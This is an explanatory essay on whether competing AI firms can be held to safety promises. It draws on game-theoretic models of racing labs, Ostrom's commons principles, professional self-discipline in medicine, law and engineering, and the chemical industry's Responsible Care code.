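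Groups did better than individuals in a game where cheating brought no advantage. Five players each chose a level of effort from one to seven, and everyone's earnings depended on the lowest choice, so a player who worked hard lost out if anyone else did not. When each player was a group of three, the players reached high effort more often and their choices were mismatched less often. A firm is in a similar position if its only reason to break an agreement is fear that its rivals will, and in that case a board may cooperate more readily than a single executive would.

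## What besides shared identity can hold members to a promise?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange to study mathematically when rivals stop. A simpler game than theirs can explain why two executives who both want restraint can fail to achieve it.

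### A promise between two firms

Suppose two AI firms promise each other to test every new model for three months before release. In each round, which might be a year, each firm decides whether to keep the promise. Each gains 3 if both keep it and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that firm gains 5, because it takes customers from the other, which gains 0.

In a single round, each firm has an incentive to free-ride because breaking the promise always leaves it better off, with 5 rather than 3 if the other firm keeps its word and 1 rather than 0 if it doesn't.

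The calculation changes if the firms expect to meet again. Suppose each keeps the promise until the other breaks it, after which neither trusts the other again. A firm that cheats earns 2 more now but 2 less in every later round (1 instead of 3). The importance of those later losses depends on *d*, the weight the firm puts on the next round compared with this one. If *d* is 0.8, a gain of 1 next round is worth 0.8 today, either because the firm is impatient or because there is a one-in-five chance that there won't be a next round.

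Keeping the promise forever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, or 3/(1 − *d*). Breaking it is worth 5 now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping it is at least as good when *d* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At *d* = 0.8, keeping the promise is worth 15 and breaking it is worth 9. At *d* = 0.4, keeping it is worth 5 and breaking it is worth about 5.7, so the firm breaks it.

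So far each firm could see what the other did. Now suppose that a firm notices the other's breach only with probability *q* in each round, and cannot infer it from its own poor sales. A firm that cheats then has a probability *q* of losing all later cooperation, which is worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today. The expected loss is at least as large as the immediate gain of 2 when *q* is at least (1 − *d*)/*d*. At *d* = 0.8, the firms must notice at least one breach in four.

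If the firms will not interact again, only an immediate penalty can deter a breach. The fine *F* multiplied by the chance *q* of having to pay it must be at least 2, so *F* must be at least 2/*q*. If the firms notice one breach in four, a fine of 8 is enough. The fine can be smaller if the firms will interact again, because the cheat also stands to lose later cooperation.

| Weight on the next round (*d*) | Value today of later cooperation | Breaches the firms must notice if there is no fine | Fine needed if they notice one breach in ten |
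|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Even all would not be enough | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | All | 18 |
| 0.6 | 3 | Two in three | 17 |
| 0.8 | 8 | One in four | 12 |
| 0.9 | 18 | One in nine | 2 |

Fines also help when firms fear that others will cheat. Even patient firms can get stuck breaking the promise in every round, because a firm that expects the other to keep cheating has no future cooperation to lose and does better by cheating too. But if cheating costs more than 2 in fines on average, a firm does better by keeping the promise whatever the other firm does.

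Shared identity too weak to sustain a promise by itself can still reduce the monitoring an association needs in this game. If a firm's managers would feel shame worth 1 to them after a breach, cheating gains them 1 instead of 2, and at *d* = 0.8 the firms need to notice only one breach in eight.

### When one firm could win outright

These calculations assume that the firms will keep needing each other's cooperation. In a race, a firm may hope to get so far ahead that it no longer does. Suppose each round carries a 25 per cent chance that one firm wins the whole market. A firm that gave the next round a weight of 0.8 should then give it 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the promise holds only if the firms detect at least two in three breaches. If the chance is 40 per cent, the weight falls to 0.48, and the promise fails even if every breach is detected.

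Cheating may also help a firm win the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game with a final prize of 100 and a prize of 4 in each round. An unsafe move took a player one and a half steps forward, while a safe move cost 1 and took the player one step. Falling behind made players turn to unsafe moves. With a final prize of 100, a breach that raised a firm's chance of winning by five percentage points would be worth another 5, so the temptation in the two-firm game would grow from 2 to 7.

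A contest therefore weakens every penalty that a firm would suffer later, including lost cooperation, a bad reputation among its peers and lost membership benefits. A fine still works when there is no next round, though it has to grow with the prize. If the firms notice one breach in four, the fine must be 28 to offset a temptation of 7. Collecting the fine from a company that may by then dominate its industry would probably require a court or a government.

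*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) explores how much a contest might matter among three AI labs. In Gan's scenario, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule that served the labs' joint interest would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6 per cent. When Gan instead let the labs choose their own speeds but awarded the prize by lottery, so that arriving early did not help, they took 55 months, with a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe.

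The contest is only part of the problem. When Gan kept it but made each lab bear the full danger created by its own research, the chance of catastrophe was 33 per cent, also far below 75. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, because Gan took the race's speed and danger from another group's scenario and fitted the strength of the contest to match. In this model, a voluntary pledge to keep to the slower common speed would not last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

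What the firms promise also matters. When Gan made every lab raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs responded by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54 per cent. Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it requires audits but sets no penalties or limit on speed.

### What lasting arrangements have in common

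In the two-firm game, one breach ends cooperation for good. Real groups seldom rely on that threat. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared accounts of 44 groups of fishermen and 47 irrigation systems, and found no case in which the users relied on it.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight "design principles" that long-lived arrangements for sharing fisheries, pastures, forests and water had in common. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* gives a version of the list, which in plain words is:

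1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most people who must follow the rules can help to change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.
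8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, local bodies work within larger ones.

Michael Cox and two colleagues later reviewed more than 100 studies of these principles, and about two-thirds supported them. But many of the people in Ostrom's cases had good reason to value future benefits highly because they expected to live beside the same neighbours for decades, and an AI firm in a race may not have such a reason.

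Clear membership matters because restraint does little good if outsiders can take whatever the members give up. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety it would get if the same rule bound every lab.

Monitoring raises *q*, but someone has to do it. Ostrom describes Japanese villages where detectives had a reason to keep looking, because they could demand cash and saké from anyone they caught breaking the rules on common land and keep it for themselves.

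How soon the monitors notice a breach can matter as much as whether they notice it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, consider two firms whose progress stays hidden until they release a model. The longer it stays hidden, the bigger the lead a firm can build by cheating before its rival responds. At moderate levels of risk, an agreement to go slowly survives only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it.

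Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* found that faster detection can also backfire when a firm that stops can't start again. If a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait for that confirmation before stopping itself. When two firms only partly trust each other, faster detection can therefore undo an agreement to stop immediately, although even faster detection restores it.

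Monitors also make mistakes, which is one reason to begin with small penalties. If each round carried a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, an agreement between two honest firms that ended at the first alarm would have only about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten rounds. Some real breaches are forgivable too. In one of Ostrom's Japanese examples, villagers cut poles on the common land before the season opened because they might otherwise have lost their vegetable crop, and the village settled for a donation to the school. A light penalty shows an offender that someone noticed and reassures everyone else that cheats are punished. A repeat offence is more likely to be deliberate, so the penalty can rise, and it must eventually exceed what the cheat gains.

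An association can collect a fine only from a member that stays, and a company will resign if the fine is greater than the value it gets from membership. Lenox gives two medieval examples of exclusion as a serious penalty. Judges appointed by the merchants at the Champagne fairs expelled traders from the fairgrounds for going back on a deal, and the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean shunned members who broke their commercial code. Exclusion hurt because merchants needed other merchants to trade with. But the more valuable membership is, the more it attracts firms that want the benefits without the effort, so the association must also screen who joins.

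When one member's carelessness can harm all the others, they have a reason to inspect and report that member. Suppose each breach in the two-firm game risked an accident, with an expected loss of 1 to each firm. Cheating would then gain a firm 1 instead of 2, and the honest firm would have its own reason to pay for inspections. If the expected loss to each firm were more than 2, neither would want to cheat and they would hardly need an association.

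Frontier AI may not be so fortunate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that would both lose their profits in a disaster. If a disaster is unlikely enough, both firms do better by racing, and even the threat of a permanent race cannot make them slow down. If it is likely enough, a leader gains by slowing down, at least briefly, even when its rival never does. At intermediate risks, either restraint or racing can last. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that slowed down temporarily while its rival raced on earned 0.340 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.345 if it kept racing. That small difference was enough to keep both firms racing, although they would have preferred to slow down together. Firms also have to believe in the danger before it can restrain them, and AI researchers disagree about how great it is.

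### A regulator who can escalate

An association may be unable to fine its members or to reach firms that never joined. A public authority backing it up could do both. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators use such powers in steps. They drew the steps as a pyramid because most cases should end near the base. The regulator starts there with persuasion. If that fails, it moves up to a warning letter, then civil and criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence.

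They reason that a well-meaning firm is hard to tell from a calculating one. A regulator that punishes everybody will make well-meaning firms resentful, and they may stop doing more than the law demands. If it only persuades, calculating firms will take advantage. A regulator that begins gently and escalates when necessary can learn from a firm's response which kind of firm it is. The middle steps matter because closing a company is so drastic that a regulator with no other penalty will rarely use it, and the company knows this.

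Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that regulators who deal with the same firms for years may grow too close to them. They wanted public-interest groups to have the same information as the regulator and to take part in the negotiations.

Gradual escalation is riskier where one breach could be catastrophic. A regulator can warn a factory about a leaking pipe and return a month later. But an AI company's first serious breach might be the release of a model that could cause enormous harm. The regulator would need the power to stop that release, because it would have no time to try the milder steps of the pyramid first.

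In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined whether pressure from regulators makes firms act on their promises. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. Some facilities had committed to self-regulation by reporting their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency, which offered reduced penalties to companies that found, disclosed and corrected them.

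Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. This fits the two-firm game, in which keeping its word is less risky for a firm if its rivals are unlikely to get away with cheating. Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through, so self-regulation was least effective at the facilities where the public most needed improvement.

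The study also found that facilities were more likely to keep a commitment they had made without an explicit threat of punishment, which the game would not predict. A company that promises under threat may only want the threat to go away. But companies that volunteer may have been more willing to comply from the start, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference the threat caused.

Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* describes the study as evidence that close monitoring by regulators matters more than their threats. It also reports Short's suggestion that activists could provide "another set of eyeballs". But an inspector who finds a violation can usually punish it, so close inspection also carries a threat of punishment. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace enforcement by deterrence.

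A companion study, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to policing themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Again, the evidence was strong only for facilities with clean records. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of facilities that had made the commitment. If close scrutiny helps make firms keep a promise, regulators may weaken the promise by relaxing their scrutiny once a firm has made it.

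### A checklist

Some of these conditions can make up for others. Firms that expect to need one another for years may keep a promise without fines, and a heavy fine can compensate for patchy monitoring. But no fine will deter a breach that nobody can detect. For any association that asks its members for a costly promise, the questions to ask are:

1. Does the promise bind every firm that could profit from the others' restraint?
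2. Is it specific enough for everyone to recognise a breach, and does it cover the things on which the firms compete?
3. Would somebody independent of the firm notice a breach before the firm had gained much from it?
4. Do penalties start small, rise with repetition and eventually cost more than cheating gains?
5. Would a firm lose more by leaving than by accepting a penalty?
6. Does one member's failure hurt the others enough to make them report it?
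7. Do the firms expect to need each other's cooperation for years, or could one of them soon win outright?
8. Can a public authority step in, with penalties that also reach firms outside the association?

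## How well have medicine, law and engineering policed their own members?

Doctors and lawyers can lose the right to practise if they break their profession's rules. Few other associations can threaten members with so serious a penalty, so these professions show how an association uses strong powers over its members.

### Guilds

Craft guilds had similar powers centuries earlier. In most European towns, anyone who wanted to practise a trade needed a licence from its guild, and guilds claimed that this protected customers from bad work. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) argues that guilds used their powers mainly to enrich their members and punished poor work too mildly to deter it. A German guild inspector complained in 1660 that "the cloth-sealing takes place very badly" and that anyone who pointed this out made enemies.

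Penalties could be severe for anyone who threatened a guild's income or its control over workers. In 1669 a town court fined a weaver a maidservant's yearly wage for letting a female servant weave. In 1781 a pinmakers' guild in Normandy fined a craftsman five years' wages for quitting his job. Guilds also relaxed their training standards for insiders. In mid-eighteenth-century Paris, fewer than half of new master goldsmiths had served a proper apprenticeship. Most of the others were masters' children or had paid for a special privilege.

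*Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (Epstein, 1998) takes a more favourable view of guilds, arguing that they existed mainly to make training possible. Masters and apprentices both needed some assurance that the apprentice would not leave as soon as he became useful and that the master would teach him. Epstein also thought that guilds' monopolies were weaker than their rules suggest. In Vienna in 1736, only 32 per cent of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to a guild.

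Epstein (2008), in *Craft guilds in the pre‐modern economy*, later accused Ogilvie of treating one German wool industry as typical of Europe. Ogilvie (2008), in *Rehabilitating the guilds*, replied that an institution can last a long time without being efficient. But the two historians held similar views on quality control, and neither account gives customers much reason to rely on a guild. Epstein considered quality control too minor to explain why guilds arose or survived, and he pointed out that city authorities and merchants could vouch for goods just as well.

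### The bargain behind a modern profession

The state reserves certain work for qualified members of a profession, and the profession promises in return to keep them competent and honest. *From Guardianship to Complicity* (Muzio, 2025) calls this a "regulative bargain". The bargain makes sense because a patient can rarely tell whether a surgeon operated well, but another surgeon often can. Sociologists disagree about why professions seek the bargain and how well they keep their side of it.

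The American sociologist Talcott Parsons thought that professions could make ordinary ambition serve the public. *The Professions and Social Structure* (1939) argues that doctors and business people both want success, rather than doctors being altruistic and business people selfish. By success, Parsons meant achieving something and having colleagues recognise it. The two groups differ in what their colleagues will accept. A business can advertise aggressively and refuse customers who may not pay, but a doctor of Parsons's day who did so would have lost standing. On this account, self-interest keeps doctors honest as long as good work earns recognition, but Parsons expected normal people to start cutting corners when recognition goes to something else.

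Harold Wilensky also took the ideal of service seriously, but he doubted that many occupations could live up to it. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) looked back on his influential 1964 paper about how occupations become professions. He thought a profession needed knowledge that was neither so general that the public already shared it nor so narrow that somebody could reduce it to a procedure. His data also suggested that working in a large organisation weakens professionals' commitment to service more than it threatens their autonomy.

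Magali Sarfatti Larson took a more suspicious view in *The Rise of Professionalism*, describing professions as groups that turn scarce expertise into protection from competition, and so into higher incomes and status. *Professions and Organizations* (Muzio and Kirkpatrick, 2011) explains that professions usually do this by controlling who can qualify and persuading the state to keep everyone else out. On this view, professions promise to police themselves partly to win protection from competition.

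Eliot Freidson, who studied American doctors, argued that a profession wins autonomy when the public believes in its commitment to service, whether or not that belief is true, as Wolinsky (1988) recounts in *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited*. After that, nobody outside the profession has the authority to check whether that belief is true. The profession may become lax and still sincerely believe that it is regulating itself.

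Abbott, in *The System of Professions*, also discusses how occupations compete for work. Accountants and lawyers both want to give tax advice, for example, and psychiatrists and psychologists both want to treat mental illness. This rivalry could give a profession a reason to discipline its members, since a scandal might help a competitor take over some of its work. But Muzio argues that disputes over which profession does what also create grey areas where nobody is clearly responsible.

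These theories are compatible. Parsons explains what might keep a member honest, Larson and Freidson explain what the profession gains from seeming honest, and Abbott explains what it could lose. The best evidence for choosing between them is how a profession treats a bad member when punishing them would embarrass the others.

### Doctors disciplining doctors

The American Medical Association adopted a code of ethics at its founding meeting in 1847. The code set out doctors' duties to patients, but it also required doctors to keep their quarrels with one another private and not to consult with practitioners who followed an "exclusive dogma", chiefly homeopaths. Local medical societies could expel a doctor who broke the code but could not stop him from practising, because most states had repealed their licensing laws in the preceding decades.

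States began to license doctors again in the 1870s, and the Supreme Court upheld their right to do so in 1889. By Wolinsky's account, organised medicine completed its bargain in about 1910, receiving broad powers over health care in exchange for a promise of better quality. Abraham Flexner published a report in 1910 on how far medical practice lagged behind medical knowledge. The number of American medical schools was already falling, and it dropped from 131 in 1910 to 95 in 1915. Training improved, but the supply of doctors shrank and five of the seven schools that trained Black doctors eventually closed.

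Doctors did much less about colleagues who had already qualified. Freidson, in *Medical Personnel*, found that their usual response to a bad colleague was to stop referring patients to him. This "boycott" did not correct the offender. He found other doctors with standards like his own, and the colleagues who disapproved of him could no longer see what he was doing.

Freidson and a co-author studied a large group practice where doctors could observe one another's work. The doctors tended to keep complaints about colleagues to themselves, so nobody put the evidence together. The group also had no penalty between a talking-to and expulsion, so it lacked the middle of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. In another study, senior hospital doctors had a formal right to give orders about their juniors' cases but instead gave advice, which the juniors could reject.

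Some sociologists, including Parsons, attributed such loose supervision to the uncertainty of medicine. Freidson replied that much of medicine is routine and has clear right and wrong answers. He thought doctors supervised each other loosely partly because they felt personally responsible for their work. A doctor who expects to take the blame for a patient's death resents being judged by someone who was not there, and expects colleagues to feel the same way. Freidson admitted that the evidence for this was slender. If he was right, the professional values that made doctors conscientious about their patients also made them reluctant to police each other.

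State medical boards have the powers the medical societies lacked. According to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Discipline*, penalties range from a compulsory course to the loss of a licence. In a typical year, about one in 200 American doctors faces disciplinary action, and about one in 1,000 faces severe action.

These averages hide large differences between states. *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, counts actions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise. Ohio's board took 1.82 a year for every 1,000 doctors and Indiana's took 0.17, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How well is the public protected from bad doctors?* Over a 35-year career, those rates would mean about 64 serious actions per 1,000 doctors in Ohio and six in Indiana. Public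 Citizen argues that doctors are unlikely to differ so much from state to state, so the gap probably reflects differences between the boards. Many doctors hold licences in states where they seldom work, which makes the comparison imperfect but could hardly explain a gap of more than tenfold.

Many doctors with bad records keep their licences. In 2011 Public Citizen examined 10,672 doctors whose hospitals or other health organisations had restricted or removed their right to treat patients there. State medical boards had taken no action against 55 per cent of them. David Studdert and colleagues reported in 2019 that more than 90 per cent of doctors with at least five paid malpractice claims were still practising. A paid claim does not prove negligence, since insurers settle some weak cases, and surgeons face more claims than most doctors. But boards seem to have less reason to ignore a hospital's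 decision to restrict a doctor, because the people who make it know the work.

Boards also depend heavily on complaints. The Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* records 9,707 in one year. Patients often cannot tell whether poor care caused a bad outcome, so when a doctor's colleagues stay silent, a board misses some of its best information.

Doctors still hold most of the seats on American medical boards. A 2025 Arizona bill would have given members of the public a majority on regulatory boards. Minutes of the Arizona Medical Board (2025) record a doctor's motion to oppose the bill, after the board noted that no medical board in the country had more public members than professional ones.

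### Why Britain brought in outsiders

British doctors lost their majority on the General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses them, after the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester. In 1976 a court convicted him of forging prescriptions to obtain pethidine, an opioid to which he was addicted. The GMC sent him a warning and let him keep practising. A public inquiry later estimated that he had murdered about 250 patients by 1998.

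Linda Reynolds, a colleague at a neighbouring surgery, told the coroner in March 1998 that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. The police investigated badly and found nothing, and Shipman killed three more people. He was caught because he had forged the will of a victim whose daughter was a solicitor.

The judge who led the inquiry, Janet Smith, concluded in 2004 that the GMC had too often put doctors' interests before patients' safety. She said this was partly because doctors elected many of its members, who could feel that they represented the profession. Since 2009 the GMC has had no elected members, and half of its council has come from outside medicine. It also lowered the standard of proof in disciplinary cases, and in 2012 it set up a separate tribunal service to hear them. Doctors must now show every five years that they are fit to practise.

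These changes probably would not have stopped Shipman, who was popular with his patients and might well have passed his appraisals. They are better suited to catching ordinary incompetence. The five-yearly check also fills a gap in the older system, which tested doctors thoroughly when they entered the profession and then relied mostly on complaints.

Lawyers in England and Wales lost much of their independence without a comparable scandal. The Law Society both campaigned for solicitors and regulated them, and clients had objected for years to how slowly it handled complaints. In 2004 David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, recommended separating the two jobs. The Legal Services Act 2007 required this and set up an ombudsman for complaints. It also created the Legal Services Board, which has a majority of non-lawyers and supervises the professions' own regulators.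 The board can set them targets, fine them and recommend that the government remove their authority.

This gives outsiders a way to act when a professional regulator is too slow. In 2023, more than £60 million of clients' money went missing from the law firm Axiom Ince. The board commissioned a review, which found that the solicitors' regulator had not acted adequately. But the review came a year after the firm collapsed, so it could only help prevent future failures.

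American lawyers answer mainly to state supreme courts, which license them and can disbar them, but court oversight did not guarantee strict enforcement. In 1970 a committee of the American Bar Association, led by the retired Supreme Court justice Tom Clark, called the state of lawyers' discipline "scandalous". It found that most lawyers were apathetic or hostile toward enforcement.

Professional discipline also has little effect when harmful work breaks no professional rule. Muzio describes how the investment bank Lehman Brothers made its debts look smaller before it collapsed in 2008 by counting certain short-term loans as sales. American law would not have allowed this, but Lehman relied on an opinion from the London law firm Linklaters that English law did. The advice appears to have been technically correct, and the lawyers do not seem to have considered how Lehman would use it in another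 country.

Muzio recommends that governments, other professions and the public share in regulation. Eriksen and Andreassen (2025) survey this and other recent research in *Professional Complexity and the Future Study of Professions*, and likewise conclude that self-regulation has been insufficient and that professions seem to need external rules and penalties.

### Engineers and their employers

Engineering is the old profession most like AI development, because most engineers work for companies. A doctor in private practice who offends one patient still has others, but an engineer who defies an employer may lose their whole income.

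In *The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971), the historian Edwin Layton described how American engineers tried to become an independent profession in the early twentieth century. Reformers wanted engineering societies to put the public first. One of them, Morris Cooke, challenged an electricity company's prices while he was Philadelphia's director of public works, and found that many of the leading experts already worked for the utilities. He then campaigned against the utilities' influence in the mechanical engineers' society.

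Layton argued that the revolt failed largely because of how engineers' careers worked. Successful engineers usually became managers, and they also led the societies. Companies supported the societies with money and with their employees' time. In 1912 the electrical engineers' institute adopted a code that made protecting a client's or employer's interests an engineer's first professional obligation.

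This complicates Parsons's theory. Engineers did seek recognition, but they got much of it from employers, and their own societies honoured people who had risen in business.

By the 1970s, leading American engineering codes put public safety first, but the engineering societies had little power to enforce them. States license engineers, but most exempt those who work for manufacturers, and many also exempt those who work for utilities. Only about one American engineer in five has a licence, so licensing boards cannot discipline most engineers by revoking one. In 2018, after gas explosions in Massachusetts killed one person and damaged many homes, federal investigators urged the state to end its exemption for utilities, and it changed the law within months.

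Engineers had no such powers when they tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had known for some time that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the rockets' joints. In July 1985 one of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly, warned his managers in writing that a failure could kill people. On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the next morning, he and his colleagues argued on a conference call that NASA should not launch, because they feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, at first supported them.

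NASA officials objected strongly, and Thiokol asked for a break to talk privately. Boisjoly and another engineer repeated their case. A senior executive, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it instead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

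The engineers' argument had weaknesses. They had seen seal damage on a warm flight as well as on the coldest one, and they did not compare the damaged flights with all the undamaged ones. That comparison would have shown damage on all of the coldest flights but on few of the others. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that both engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damaged seals as normal. If she is right, a stronger professional body might not have stopped earlier flights, because the engineers themselves had approved them.

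On the night before the launch, however, the engineers did object, and their professional duty gave them no authority to stop it. When McDonald refused to sign the form, someone else signed it. Critics of Freidson had argued that doctors were losing their independence as they became employees, and he replied that they still took orders only from other doctors. Thiokol's engineers also answered to an engineer, Lund, but he overruled them after his superior asked him to think like a manager.

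After McDonald and Boisjoly told a presidential commission what had happened, Thiokol moved both men away from their previous responsibilities. The company gave in and restored McDonald to his position after members of Congress threatened its NASA contracts, a threat no engineering society could have made.

### Which powers did the work

Control of entry changed medicine the most. It closed weak schools and kept untrained people out, which the 1847 code could not do. It also raised members' incomes, which gave professions a financial reason to use it. American courts have since struck down some of the professions' other restraints on competition. But good training did not guarantee good conduct later. Freidson noted that the few available studies found at best a very weak link between doctors' education and their later performance, and he thought the organisation of their work mattered more.

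Professional bodies have authority over people who have already qualified because they can threaten their livelihoods. The American figures show that this threat did little when colleagues kept quiet or boards were reluctant to act. Most engineers faced the threat from their employer rather than their profession. AI researchers are in the same position because they need no licence, whether or not their work counts as a profession.

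Outside review made professional bodies more willing to use the powers they had. The GMC could have removed Shipman from the register in 1976, and the Law Society could have dealt with complaints faster, but both changed substantially only after the government intervened. It is harder to show that patients and clients are safer as a result, because a rise in disciplinary cases could mean either worse conduct or better detection. Medicine and law had long training, a strong shared identity and the power to end a career, but outsiders still had to push them to discipline their members.

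## Did the chemical industry's safety code change its members' conduct?

Medical boards and bar associations had severe penalties but were slow to use them. The main trade association of the American chemical industry punished almost nobody under its safety code, Responsible Care, but brought competing firms together at thousands of meetings a year. This made the code a good test of whether regular contact and fear of embarrassment can hold firms to a promise.

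### What members promised

The Bhopal accident of 1984 was the worst of several events that damaged the industry's reputation. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Polls also found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded by making its safety code, Responsible Care, a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output.

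The programme's six codes covered emergencies and community relations, pollution, chemical process safety, employees' health, distribution, and customers' use of the products, and listed more than 100 practices. The codes specified what firms should set up, but each firm chose its own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

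Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody from outside had to check it. At first only the consultant who added up the results knew how any one firm was doing, as Nash recounts in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002). From 1996 the association gave a committee of its board the names of lagging firms, and board members and staff urged those firms to do more. A board member described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association maintained that it had never expelled a member.

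Members had also promised to make their safety policies public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, tested this in 1992 by telephoning 192 member plants with nine questions. Fifty-eight per cent of the plants responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question, or about one plant in ten overall. When the group tried again in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

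The code did change some practices. Nash describes interviews at 16 mid-sized member firms in 1995. Managers at some firms said the code had only led them to write down what they already did, while others called it a new way of thinking. But all 16 firms had begun to audit the companies that transported their chemicals, and nearly all had involved more employees in dealing with the local community. The changes were thus most consistent in how firms treated outsiders, and varied much more inside the plants.

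### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their releases of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996.

They first weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is. Federal rules require emergency action after a spill of one pound of arsenic but only after a spill of 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. Because large plants release more than small ones and some products are dirtier to make than others, they then estimated, for every sector and year, how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally release. They recorded how far each plant was above or below that amount. A firm's score was the average for its plants, and a falling score meant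 the firm had improved.

Dirtier firms were more likely to be members. Large firms, well-known firms and firms concentrated in chemicals were also more likely to join, as one would expect from Olson's argument. King and Lenox think dirty firms may have wanted a kind of insurance, because after an accident a member could point to the code as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

Once the code was in force, members improved more slowly than non-members of similar size, sector and starting point. But members may also have differed from non-members in ways that nobody measured. A second model controlled for any such differences that stayed constant over time, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. However, its estimate depended only on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the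 code had slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

Across the industry, total releases, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half. By one estimate, non-members' yearly reductions grew by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' grew by only about 2. This may be because campaigners and regulators turned their attention to the firms that had not joined, in which case the code helped to reduce pollution mainly among non-members.

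A firm that finds pollution hard to cut may join for the good publicity, and it would then improve slowly with or without the code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining by using instrumental variables, a method that relies on finding something that pushes firms to join but does not otherwise affect the outcome. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey makes membership worthwhile for Dow, its plant in Louisiana also comes under the code. Nothing else has changed in Louisiana, so that plant's later emissions can show the effect of membership. The method would go wrong if Dow also used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, but the error would make the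 code look better than it was.

Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside the code. Plants in general were cutting their pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the increase equalled nearly four years of reductions.

The exact figure is less reliable than its direction. The earlier version covered fewer plants, measured pollution per employee, and found no significant average effect, with a likely range from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. All these studies also rely on firms' own reports. If joining made a firm measure its releases more carefully, its reported pollution would rise even if its actual pollution had not. But neither team found evidence that the code reduced its members' pollution.

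### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

The same two economists reached a more encouraging result about safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They examined 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

Members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants, at 1.59 a year for every 100 plants compared with 1.12, according to the researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* But members ran bigger plants in more polluting lines of business, so this difference doesn't show the code's effect. The researchers estimated in two ways how many accidents the members' plants would have had without the code.

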